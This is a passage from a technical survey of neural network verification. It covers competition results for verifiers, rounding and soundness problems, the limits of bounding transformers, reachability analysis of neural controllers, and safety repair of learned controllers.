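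Because the problem is NP-complete, a single input is enough to prove a network unsafe, but no known method guarantees a short proof of safety for every safe network. A proof by branch and bound may need exponentially many branches.

### Where these methods came from

Network verifiers draw on several older fields. PyRAT's developers describe it as a tool for abstract interpretation, the branch of program analysis that includes Cousot and Halbwachs's work on linear relations. The verifier Bright takes its linear bounds from α-CROWN, β-CROWN and a 2019 paper by Gagandeep Singh and co-authors that presents such bounds as an abstract domain. NeuralSAT adopts the architecture of SMT solvers. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks, and Li and colleagues contrast its usual method with earlier work based on convex optimisation.

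Research on hybrid systems also contributed to neural network verification. CORA analysed continuous and hybrid systems before its developers extended it to neural networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which bounds parts of language models, cites Antoine Girard's 2005 paper from a hybrid-systems conference for the zonotopes it uses.

Neither the 1971 paper of Bertsekas and Rhodes nor the 1995 paper of Alur and his co-authors appears among the 144 references of Ladner and colleagues, or in the bibliography of *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. This is only limited evidence against a connection, since both bibliographies mainly list recent work. The 1995 paper has at least an indirect connection, because it helped to found the field that later supplied zonotopes, and it drew on the same tradition of program analysis as PyRAT. For the 1971 paper, the only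 connection found so far is the resemblance to a one-move game. Interest in robustness grew after Christian Szegedy and co-authors published their discovery in 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers every year on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances in total, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit.

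α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of the instances. Vibecheck solved 92 percent, PyRAT 79 and NeuralSAT 78. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for a counterexample and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It solved 46 percent.

These totals give small networks a lot of weight, because nearly a third of all instances come from one benchmark with about 4,000 parameters per network. The shares for individual benchmarks vary more:

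| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT (zonotopes) | NNV (star sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 96.9% | 83.2% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 35.0% | none |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 59.5% | 52.5% |
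| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 83.3% | none |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its instances change only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their proposers removed the instances that a basic version of CROWN could verify.

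The tool ACT came tenth overall but reported that it had proved all 200 transformer instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is badly suited to confirming it, because its proposers removed the instances for which they could find a counterexample. They warn that the remaining instances may not expose unsound verifiers.

Training can make a network easier to verify by penalising loose bounds, a technique called *certified training*. In one benchmark of six networks trained this way, the standard network for CIFAR-10 and pixel changes of up to 2/255 classifies 83.5 percent of test images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0 percent. A wider version classifies 85.4 percent correctly but is provably robust on only 60.3 percent. However, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6 percent of images for the first network and 14.3 percent for the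 second, even with 1,000 seconds per image. The true shares of robust images could therefore be as high as 72.6 and 74.6 percent, so the wider network may be the more robust one.

### Wrong answers

A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple and 10 for ACT. SobolBox had two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. These figures include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they are not a count of unsound proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples Agate wrote out.

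Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, had no incorrect results. That is a good record for software that people didn't write by hand, but the organisers can refute a false claim of safety only if somebody produces a counterexample.

SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports "safe" if the range it finds contains no violation. The range is an under-approximation, so this does not prove that the network is safe, and the tool's developer says that these answers are unsound. Yet SobolBox got full marks on a benchmark with an aircraft-taxiing network, including points for 59 instances it declared safe. On an image generator, two of its answers were wrong.

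Some benchmarks, such as SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, therefore have answers that their makers know in advance. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. It led to eight penalties for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark.

### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

The mathematics of these methods assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. A program that computes

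$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216$$

at $x = 1$ therefore returns 0, although the exact answer is 1. Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but a small error can still change the result if two scores are almost equal.

Rounding causes two problems. First, the verifier's bounds may be slightly wrong, so that it reports a margin just above zero when the true margin is just below. It can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense on CPUs, but they don't claim this for GPUs. Second, the running network doesn't compute the exact function. Its results may depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so a proof about the exact function may not hold for the deployed program.

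The competition used to accept counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions, so one tool could prove a network safe while another found a "counterexample", and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its conditions exactly and computed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. A tool whose counterexample misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001 still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise a tool that reported "safe".

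A verifier is also a large program that may contain ordinary bugs. One remedy is for it to produce a proof that a much smaller program can check. Such a proof could list the splits, together with a contradiction for every branch. For the absolute-value network, suppose that the outputs $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the two units could add up to 1.1. The relaxation gives

$$t_1 \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad t_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

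Adding the two inequalities gives $t_1 + t_2 \le 1$, which is a contradiction. To check this step, a checker needs only the instruction to add them, which it can do with exact fractions. It must also confirm that the relaxation is valid and that the branches cover every case. For hard instances, the list of branches may be very long. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs of this kind as a long-term goal for the competition.

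### What remains out of range for large models

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are hard to bound because their attention layers multiply computed values together. Suppose two values $p$ and $q$ lie between −1 and 1. The best linear lower bounds on their product are $p + q - 1$ and $-p - q - 1$. At $p = q = 0$, both bounds equal −1, although the product is 0. Such errors pass through every later layer. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their proposers also replaced one standard component with a simpler one.

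Text adds a further difficulty because it consists of separate tokens, which are words or parts of words, whereas a pixel can vary within an interval. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $4 \times 10^{37}$ possible texts of eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try a number of texts proportional to this total. A verifier that reads the weights can do better, but it needs a compact description of the permitted texts, such as a grammar.

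According to the same paper, a limit on a network's overall sensitivity would probably not help. If each of 12 layers can at most double a change in its input, the combined limit is a factor of 4,096, which is too loose to be useful. Forcing the limit down would weaken the sharp distinctions that attention has to make.

Researchers can avoid the problem of separate tokens by perturbing the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and for GPT-2. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, random samples and targeted attacks found no false certificates in 450 tests, but the share of cases it could certify at a perturbation size of 0.002 fell from 54 to 40 percent. The factor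 is based on tests, so these certificates are weaker than a sound verifier's proofs.

Researchers can also verify parts of a model. To understand what a layer does, they often train a simpler network to imitate it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* bounds how far the imitation can deviate from the original over a set of inputs, mainly for GPT-2. It finds substantial deviations in every layer, and reduces them by about 90 percent with training that takes the bounds into account.

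The paper also gives an example from a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. In a sentence about culturing a sample, it allows changes as small as replacing "someone" with "somebody". It then searches the convex hull of the resulting internal values and finds a point where all the leading biological features disappear from the interpretation. But the hull also contains points that no sentence produces, so this may be the same kind of false alarm that convex hulls cause for hybrid automata.

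The safeNLP benchmark has this limitation too. It concerns filters that recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, which a small network classifies. For each sentence, the input set is a box around the embeddings of several rewordings. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 instances and found counterexamples for the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof doesn't cover every rewording either, because the embedding of a new one may lie outside the box. The language model that computes the embeddings isn't part of the verified network.

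A more basic obstacle to verifying a chatbot's answers is that the verifier needs a formula for the unsafe outputs. "The score for class $c$ is not the highest" is such a formula, but nobody has one for "this answer would help someone do harm". One could train a second network to flag harmful answers and verify the two networks together, but this would prove only that the second network never flags an answer.

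## Following a neural controller forward in time

When a neural network controls a physical process, each of its outputs affects its later inputs, so bounding its outputs for a single set of inputs isn't enough. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the combination a *neural network control system*. A differential equation or a hybrid automaton usually describes the process, and the network runs in a loop:

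1. Sensors measure the state $x$.
2. The network computes the control $u = N(x)$.
3. The actuator holds $u$ constant for a fixed period while the process evolves.
4. The loop starts again from the new state.

This loop is a hybrid automaton with a single location. Its variables are the process state, a clock, and the held control $u$, which has rate 0. When the clock reaches the end of the period, the automaton must jump, which resets the clock and sets $u$ to $N(x)$. Compared with the automata of 1995, the new difficulty is that a neural network computes the value assigned in the jump.

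Whether the system is safe can depend on how long the actuator holds each control. Suppose the process is $\dot x = u$ and the network computes $u = -0.5x$. If the network updated $u$ continuously, the state would decay to zero. If the actuator holds each control for 1 second, the state halves every second. If it holds each control for 5 seconds, the state is multiplied by $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$ every period, so it oscillates around zero with growing amplitude.

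### Losing the link between state and control

With a period of 1 second, the loop is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -0.5\,x_k.$$

Suppose the state $x$ starts between −1 and 1. The next state then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but the obvious method gives a wider range. It uses a network verifier to bound $u$, then a reachability tool to bound the next state. The verifier correctly finds that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but adding this interval to the one for $x$ puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5.

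| Steps | True half-width | Half-width with separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

The error comes from combinations such as $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$, which two separate intervals allow even though the network outputs −0.5 at $x = 1$. A more precise network verifier wouldn't help, because the bounds on $u$ are already exact.

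The remedy is to bound the control by formulas in $x$ instead of by numbers. Suppose a network is only approximately linear, and a verifier proves

$$-0.5x - 0.1 \ \le\ N(x) \ \le\ -0.5x + 0.1.$$

Adding $x$ throughout shows that the next state is within 0.1 of $0.5x$. A half-width of $h$ therefore becomes $0.5h + 0.1$, and repeated steps bring it down towards 0.2.

Li and colleagues automate this by treating the network and the process as one *computation graph*, a list of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. CROWN then works back from the next state to the current one. In the example, $x$ affects the next state directly, with coefficient 1, and through the network, with coefficient −0.5. CROWN adds the two and gets 0.5. The program encloses the next state in a box and repeats the calculation from there. In several dimensions, enclosing the state in a box at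 each step brings back the wrapping effect. Putting several steps into one graph would avoid the intermediate boxes, but the graph would have more units to approximate.

Taylor models, whose polynomials Le and colleagues write in terms of the *initial* state, keep the link over many steps. In the example, the first step gives $x_1 = 0.5x_0 + e_1$, where $|e_1| \le 0.1$. The second step combines the polynomial parts correctly and gets $0.25x_0$. However, $e_1$ now affects $x_2$ both directly and through the control, and interval arithmetic adds the two effects:

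$$0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25 \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad 0.1 - 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.$$

The last 0.1 in each sum is the new error from the second step. After ten steps the error interval has a half-width of about 11, although the true error stays below 0.2. The polynomials preserve the dependence of the control on the state, but the error intervals do not.

*Symbolic remainders* solve this by giving each error its own variable, so that $e_1 - 0.5e_1$ becomes $0.5e_1$. These variables accumulate like the generators of a zonotope, so the program must merge some of them during a long run.

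### Verisig: the network as a hybrid automaton

Verisig, one of the early tools for these systems, turns the network itself into part of a hybrid automaton. It was designed for networks with smooth units such as the *sigmoid*, whose derivative is a simple formula in its own value:

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad s'(z) = s(z)\,\big(1 - s(z)\big).$$

To compute $s(z)$ for a given input $z$, let $g(t) = s(tz)$ and let $t$ run from 0 to 1. Then

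$$g(0) = \tfrac12, \qquad \dot g = z\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(1) = s(z).$$

For $z = 2$, the variable $g$ starts at 0.5 and rises to $s(2) \approx 0.88$, so evaluating a unit is the same as following a differential equation for one time unit.

All units in a layer can do this simultaneously, so each layer becomes a location. A jump at the end of each layer computes the weighted sums for the next. The process has rate 0 in these locations, because the time spent there is only a mathematical device. After the last layer, a jump sets the control, and the process runs for one period of real time. An existing tool for nonlinear hybrid automata can analyse the combined automaton, and Verisig used Flow\*. The same Taylor models then represent both the process and the network, which preserves the link between state and control.

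Of the methods in this section, Verisig makes the most direct use of the 1995 model. Rajeev Alur, who worked on that model, is also listed as one of Verisig's five authors in the bibliography of *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022). Verisig's automaton isn't a *linear* hybrid automaton, though, because the rate of $g$ depends on $g$ and $z$, so the exact polyhedral procedure doesn't apply.

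The translation also requires a lot of computation, because every unit adds a variable and every layer needs its own flowpipe at each control step. A network with three layers needs 150 flowpipes over 50 control steps, in addition to those for the process. A later version of Verisig therefore computes Taylor models for the units directly.

Le and colleagues, who include Verisig's first author Radoslav Ivanov, use a similar construction for a controller that isn't a network. Their controller plans several controls ahead and improves the plan by gradient descent. They add the planned controls to the state and treat each gradient step as a transition during which the process stands still. They aim to cover five seconds of operation at ten control steps per second. This requires 250 gradient steps in a row for a quadrotor, at five per control step, and 400 for a cart with a pole, at eight per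 control step.

### Polynomials and star sets

ReachNN replaces the whole network with a polynomial and a bound on the error. It uses *Bernstein polynomials*, which Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, define as weighted sums of certain basis polynomials on an interval. If the weights are a function's values at equally spaced points, the sum approximates the function. For a ReLU between −1 and 1, the values at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1, which give

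$$P(x) = \frac{(x+1)^2}{4}.$$

This curve is never below the ReLU and at most 0.25 above it. The parallel lines that zonotope methods use are 0.5 apart on the same interval, so the curve fits twice as closely.

For a whole network, ReachNN derives the error bound from a limit on how fast the output can change. It evaluates the network on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A polynomial of degree 3 in each input requires 256 grid points for four inputs and nearly 17 million for twelve.

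POLAR avoids this grid by approximating each unit separately with a polynomial and an error interval. It combines these from layer to layer as Taylor models and uses symbolic remainders to limit the growth of the errors.

Tsujio and colleagues instead train networks whose units are Bernstein polynomials, so the units don't need to be approximated. Such a polynomial always lies between its smallest and largest weight, which gives quick bounds. The networks model the physical process, while ordinary software controls it.

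NNV uses star sets for the network. In the linear example, it could write the state as $x = \alpha$ and the control as $u = -0.5\alpha$, so their sum would be exactly $0.5\alpha$. For nonlinear processes, NNV passes the sets to CORA, according to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* on neural-network control systems (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). This transfer preserves the link between state and control only if both programs keep the same coefficients.

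### What the tools can verify

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the latest competition in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on the same subject. Four tools tried 12 test problems:

- CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, whose points are polynomials in the coefficients, so the sets can be curved.
- CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Flow\*'s Taylor models for the process.
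- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the process.
- immrax combines CROWN with boxes or polyhedra and assumes that the network acts continuously.

The table gives times in seconds for the three tools that model the holding period. A dash means the tool has no proof for the full problem.

| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
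| Car behind a braking car | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU network | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Vehicle driving to a goal | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | 4 | – | 67 | 825 |
| Robot passing an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | – |
| Robot passing an obstacle, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
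| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – |

The networks are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. Network verifiers can analyse far larger networks in isolation, but here the program has to pass the growing set through the network dozens or hundreds of times.

The quadrotor shows how differently the tools scale. Its position and velocity each start within 0.4 of zero in all three directions. CORA took half a minute, while CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting values were within 0.004 of zero, a hundredth of the original range.

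The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. Of two networks that steer the same robot past the same obstacle, one learned from individual states and the other from sets of states, so that small changes in its input would have less effect. CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 25 parts for the second, compared with 640 for the first.

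No tool has verified the docking problem. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target:

$$\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} \ \le\ 0.2 + 0.002054\,\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}.$$

Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear requirement. It can't be the only reason, because CORA's computed set grows so large over time that it would prevent a proof of almost any requirement. The initial set also leaves a very small margin. At its worst corner, where both positions are 70 and both velocities are 0.28, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach verified the problem with velocities of at most 0.14, which give a margin of about 0.2 at the corresponding corner.

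Frequent control steps also make verification harder. In the cart-pole problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers 10 seconds, so the program has to pass through the network 500 times. Only CORA found a proof, and only for an initial set shrunk to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which is under 3 percent of the original volume.

Some controllers were unsafe. For a simplified aeroplane with 12 state variables, JuliaReach found a violation within seven control steps by starting from the highest value in each dimension. CORA also looks for violations by simulation. When it finds one, it repeats the run with reachable sets, because a simulation with rounding errors doesn't prove that the violation is real.

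VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses its previous advisory to choose among nine networks, so the previous advisory acts as a location. The pilot may follow most advisories with any of three accelerations, so ten steps allow up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. The organisers let tools use just one acceleration per step, either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach found the system safe with the first rule and unsafe with the second. At 19.5 feet per second it is safe with both, but this doesn't prove safety for all sequences, because an acceleration that looks harmless at one step may lead to a different advisory at the next and a worse outcome later.

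The holding period also changed the result for a network that balances a single pendulum. The network passes when the actuator holds each control for 0.05 seconds, but fails in immrax's continuous version. A simulation from one corner of the initial set confirms the failure, so over-approximation isn't the cause. For the rotating rigid body, the report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, but its text describes it as a proof.

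The problems were the same as in 2025, when NNV also took part. The four returning tools verified essentially the same ones as before. JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

### Proofs for unlimited time

All these proofs cover only a fixed number of seconds. When a ReLU network controls a linear process in discrete time, any fixed number of steps can be written as one larger ReLU network. An exact verifier can in principle always settle the question by going through the larger network's on/off patterns. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can settle every case.

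The proof can imitate a two-counter machine, as for hybrid automata, and again store a counter value $n$ as $a = 1/2^n$. For each line of the machine's program, keep a variable $q$ that is 1 if the machine is at that line and 0 otherwise. ReLUs can then do everything the machine needs:

- $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + q - 1)$ equals $a$ if the machine is at the line, and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying the result by one half adds 1 to the counter, and multiplying it by 2 subtracts 1.
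- $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ equals 1 if the counter is at zero, and 0 otherwise. The network can use this value to choose the next line.

A fixed ReLU network can therefore carry out one step of the machine. If the network outputs the difference between the new and old values and controls the process $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$, the loop reaches a state in which the "halt" variable is 1 exactly when the machine halts. So reachability is undecidable even with no disturbance, a single initial state, and every variable between 0 and 1. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that networks that feed their outputs back to themselves can simulate any Turing machine. As with the clocks of the hybrid automata, the construction depends on numbers with unlimited precision.

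Many individual loops still have simple proofs. In the approximately linear example, one step takes the interval from −1 to 1 into the interval from −0.6 to 0.6, so a state that starts in the first interval never leaves it. Control theorists call this property positive invariance, and a program can check for it whenever it computes a new reachable set.

Another option is to look for a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which resembles an energy that the controller drains from the system. It is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere. Let $g(x)$ be the state one step after $x$, and $B$ a box around the desired state. Li and colleagues have the verifier check, for every $x$ in $B$, that

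$$V(x) \ge \rho \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Big( V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \in B \Big).$$

The user chooses the positive numbers $\rho$ and $\kappa$. From any state in $B$ with $V(x) < \rho$, the next state is also in $B$ and has lower energy, so the same reasoning applies to it. The state therefore stays in this region forever and approaches the desired state. The first alternative is needed because α,β-CROWN can only check conditions on boxes, and the region with $V(x) < \rho$ is usually not a box.

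A disturbance $w$ can add energy, so the condition then becomes

$$V(g(x,w)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) + \psi(w).$$

If $\psi(w)$ is at most $v$ and $v/\kappa \le \rho$, the region is still invariant. Take $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$ with $|w_k| \le 0.1$, and let $V(x) = x^2$. Since $(0.5x + w)^2 \le 0.5x^2 + 2w^2$, the condition holds with $\kappa = 0.5$ and $v = 0.02$. We can then choose $\rho = 0.04$, so a state that starts within 0.2 of zero stays within 0.2 of zero. No smaller interval around zero is invariant.

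The verifier only has to check one step of the loop, however long the system will run, but someone has to supply $V$. Researchers often train it as a second neural network, together with the controller, and use the verifier's counterexamples as further training data. If the check fails, the controller may still be safe, because another $V$ might work.

### When the model of the process is wrong

A proof covers only the modelled process, and the models in these tests are simple. The competition's aeroplane has a mass of 1 and a gravitational acceleration of 1, and its pendulum has no friction. In the cruise-control problem, the car in front responds to a constant braking command of −2 for five seconds, so the proof doesn't cover a driver who brakes harder. These simplifications are fine for comparing tools, but the results aren't evidence that any real vehicle is safe.

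For a real system, engineers take the equations from physics and estimate the constants, or train a model on recorded behaviour. Tsujio and colleagues use a trained network $\mathcal{N}_f$ and write the process as

$$x_{t+1} = \mathcal{N}_f(x_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the model's error. They assume that a bound on this error is given. Finding one may be the hardest part, because the largest error in the recorded data isn't necessarily the largest that can occur. A trained model may also be much less accurate in situations that are rare in its data, and the states just before an accident are likely to be among them.

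If the bound is too small, the consequences depend on the system. For $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$, a disturbance of up to 0.15 instead of 0.1 lets the state go as far as 0.3 from zero instead of 0.2. Bertsekas and Rhodes's method can hold the doubling system only against pushes of up to 0.5, so a slightly larger bound removes the guarantee altogether. A proof for one bound doesn't show which of these would happen, so the analysis is worth repeating with larger bounds.

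Errors in the constants need separate treatment. Suppose the actuator is stronger or weaker than expected, so that the process is $x_{k+1} = x_k + b\,u_k$ with $b$ between 0.8 and 1.2. With $u = -0.5x$, each step multiplies the state by a number between 0.4 and 0.6, so the state still approaches zero. At $b = 5$ the factor would be −1.5 and the controller would be unstable. A program can include $b$ as a variable that never changes, as HyTech did with unknown parameters.

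The type of disturbance matters too. For the vehicle driving to a goal, JuliaReach again treats the disturbance, an acceleration error of up to 0.0001, as an unknown constant.

### Controllers that see through a camera

No controller in the competition has more than 12 inputs, while a camera image has thousands. But the main obstacle is that the program needs a description of the images a camera could record in each state. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise and no camera would record them, and no simple equation describes how a runway looks from a given position.

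One solution is to replace the camera and the vision network with a bound on their error, as Lin and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. This makes the problem small again, but the bound comes from test images and may not hold for other images.

For the same taxiing task, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained an image generator, a network that turns the aircraft's position and a few other numbers into a picture of the runway. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with few inputs, which existing tools can analyse. The proof then covers every image that the generator can produce. Testing is again needed to check whether real images are among these. For example, a generator trained on clear-weather images wouldn't produce foggy ones, so the proof wouldn't cover fog.

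### Repairing a controller when the proof fails

A failed proof leaves the engineer with a controller that may be unsafe. Retraining may fix the problem but can cause new ones elsewhere, because it changes the whole network. Blocking only the last action before a violation may be too late. For example, a car that approaches an obstacle at 8 metres per second and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 12 metres from the obstacle, no action can prevent a collision.

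In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present ReachECO, a method that uses the failed analysis to find where the controller should have acted differently. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of boxes, called *cells*, and apply one fixed action in each. These controllers are trained by gradient descent and then converted into circuits of small lookup tables. Because the action within a cell is known exactly, the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's output. It only has to follow the process and split the resulting sets of states at the borders between cells.

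The repair proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes step by step until one of them could lead to an unsafe state.
2. Look for another action in that box that avoids the danger.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action there, followed by a suitable action in every box it could lead to. If necessary, go back further. Boxes from which no action helps join a growing *losing set* that later searches avoid.
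4. Combine the repairs. Two searches may demand different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies them all, preferably close to the original.
5. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The search in the third step has the form

$$\exists a_0 \ \ \forall B_1 \ \ \exists a_1 \ \ \forall B_2 \ \dots$$

where each $B_i$ ranges over the boxes to which the previous action could lead. Bertsekas and Rhodes's recursion alternates in the same way. There the "for all" covers Nature's disturbances, and here it covers all the boxes that the enclosure of the next states touches. The two older lines of research meet in this work. Thomas Henzinger, a co-author of the 1995 paper, is one of its authors, and its bibliography includes Bertsekas's 1972 paper.

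Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, and that any controller it returns without answering "unknown" is safe in the model. If the search tries every action, the procedure also finds a repair whenever one exists for the given cells and enclosures. Trying every action is usually too slow, so they limit the search to a few.

They tested ReachECO on three problems. In the first, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The initial set covers about 96 percent of the states where the cars are within a distance of 100 and a collision is still avoidable. ReachECO repaired all five controllers in 19 seconds on average, with full braking as the only alternative action. In every case the reachable set stopped growing, so the proofs hold for unlimited time. The repairs also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

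Knowing the losing set makes the search much faster. With initial distances of up to 30 and 11 alternative actions, ReachECO took 163 seconds when it didn't record losing states, 29 seconds when it recorded them during the search, and 3 seconds when it had the exact losing set from the start.

For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained the same type of controller on failures found by a verifier. This also led to a proof, but it changed the controller's behaviour in 97 percent of cases, whereas ReachECO changed it in 8 percent with the same information. Another method fine-tuned conventional networks without a verifier, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in all tests.

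In the second problem, a spacecraft docks with another. ReachECO certified three controllers as safe until docking. The controller that had most often been unsafe needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. This result doesn't solve the competition's docking problem, which concerns a particular tanh network.

The third problem shows why a repair isn't always an improvement. A controller steered a car through 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. The simulated runs almost never enter several of the repaired regions. The controller may have had rare faults there, or the verifier may have raised false alarms because its sets were too large. If the alarms were false, the original controller was already safe and the repair only made a proof possible.

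The guarantee depends on correct enclosures of the process between control steps. Kresse and colleagues derived these separately for each problem, initially with the help of generative AI, and then checked them. The enclosures are fairly coarse, and the systems have few variables. Searches far into the future still take a lot of computation. A conventional network would need a different method, since it has no cells with actions that could be changed individually.

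## Working backward from unsafe states through a neural controller

A program can also analyse a neural controller backward from the unsafe states, much as Bertsekas and Rhodes's recursion works backward from a target. The network $N$ determines the control as $u = N(x)$, so the recursion no longer searches for a suitable control, and only the disturbance remains free.

### States that may enter, and states that must

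Suppose a controller halves the state at every step, a disturbance pushes it by up to 0.25, and states of 1 or more are unsafe:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.25.$$

From $x$, the next state can be anywhere between $0.5x - 0.25$ and $0.5x + 0.25$. The upper end is at least 1 if $x \ge 1.5$, and the lower end is at least 1 if $x \ge 2.5$. An unsafe state may therefore follow a state of 2, depending on the push, and must follow a state of 2.5 or more.

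In general, let $\mathrm{next}(x)$ be the set of states that can follow $x$. For a set $Z$,

$$\mathrm{May}(Z) = \{x : \mathrm{next}(x) \cap Z \ne \emptyset\}, \qquad \mathrm{Must}(Z) = \{x : \mathrm{next}(x) \subseteq Z\}.$$

The backward procedure of 1995 uses the may-enter set. The 1971 recursion reduces to the must-enter set when only one control is permitted. Each set determines the other, because a state may enter $Z$ exactly when it isn't certain to land outside $Z$.

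Proving safety requires an over-approximation of the may-enter set of the unsafe states, while proving that the system reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the goal's must-enter set.

Confusing the must-enter set with the may-enter set can hide a collision. If the unsafe region were instead a narrow obstacle from 1 to 1.2, the must-enter set would be empty, because the possible next states always span a range of 0.5 and no state is certain to hit the obstacle. But the may-enter set would run from 1.5 to 2.9. For example, a state of 2 leads to somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25, which includes the obstacle.

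*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026), a short outline without results, defines only the must-enter set and uses it for both goals and unsafe states. Read literally, its safety condition would miss the narrow obstacle. However, its optimisation problem allows any disturbance that leads into the target, so it encloses the may-enter set. The full paper, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026), defines the two sets separately.

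In the original example, the states that may be unsafe one step later are those from 1.5 upward. For two and three steps, the thresholds are 2.5 and 4.5. All of these states are already unsafe, so the backward search adds no new states in its first round and can stop. Every start below 1 is therefore safe forever.

### Why programs don't run the network in reverse

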